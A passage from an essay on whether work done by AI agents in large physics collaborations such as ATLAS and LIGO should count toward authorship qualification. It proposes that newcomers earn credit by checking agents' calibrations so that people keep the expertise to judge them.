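An AI agent might now do many ATLAS qualification tasks, such as maintaining software or recalculating a calibration. Collaborations don't appear to have published rules on whether work done by an AI agent can earn authorship, so the answer here is inferred from their rules for people.

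Service work spreads the burden of running an experiment, trains newcomers, lets colleagues observe them and discourages people who aren't committed. An AI agent can take over the burden, for example by aligning the muon chambers well enough to give the analysts what they need. It might also reduce free-riding, since an institute would gain less by avoiding a job that now took little effort.

The other functions mostly disappear. A student whose agent recalculates a calibration over a weekend learns little about the detector. Her supervisor sees a good result but can't tell how she would handle a dull task unsupervised. The six months of work that deterred people who wanted one famous paper could shrink to a few days, and physics would then have the same problem as Ghostty.

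The agent doesn't qualify for anything, because it can't answer for a paper. Its developer shouldn't qualify either, just as the manufacturer of a soldering iron doesn't. The institute could reasonably get credit towards the service it owes if it pays for the agent and promises to correct the agent's mistakes. The person who directed the agent should qualify for her own work, which might include choosing the method, designing tests, and finding and fixing errors.

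The LIGO formula would handle this better than a rule based on finished tasks. It counts a person's hours, so a member who spends seven hours a week checking an agent has a work contribution of 0.2, even if the agent does as much as ten people. Measuring effort, normally a weakness of the formula, here prevents members from claiming the agent's work as their own. Oddly, though, a group that owes 70 hours a week would still owe them after an agent had taken over its calibration, because the agent isn't a member. LIGO would have to find the group other work or reduce the requirement.

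Checking AI work could become the new qualification task. A newcomer could recalculate a random sample of an agent's calibrations by an independent method, look into any disagreements, and explain the results to an expert without the agent's help. She would learn how the detector works, and her supervisor could see whether she reported an awkward discrepancy or explained it away. The collaboration could also plant a few known errors to see whether she found them, which is hard to do with ordinary service work. The collaboration would also gain some of the reviewing capacity that He and colleagues found in short supply.

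This would cost more than letting the agent work alone, and institutes would be tempted to cut it once the agent had a good record. But the people who can judge an agent's calibration today mostly learned how by doing calibrations themselves. If newcomers stop doing any, in 15 years a collaboration could have very few members who can tell when an agent is wrong, even if plenty are willing to sponsor one.
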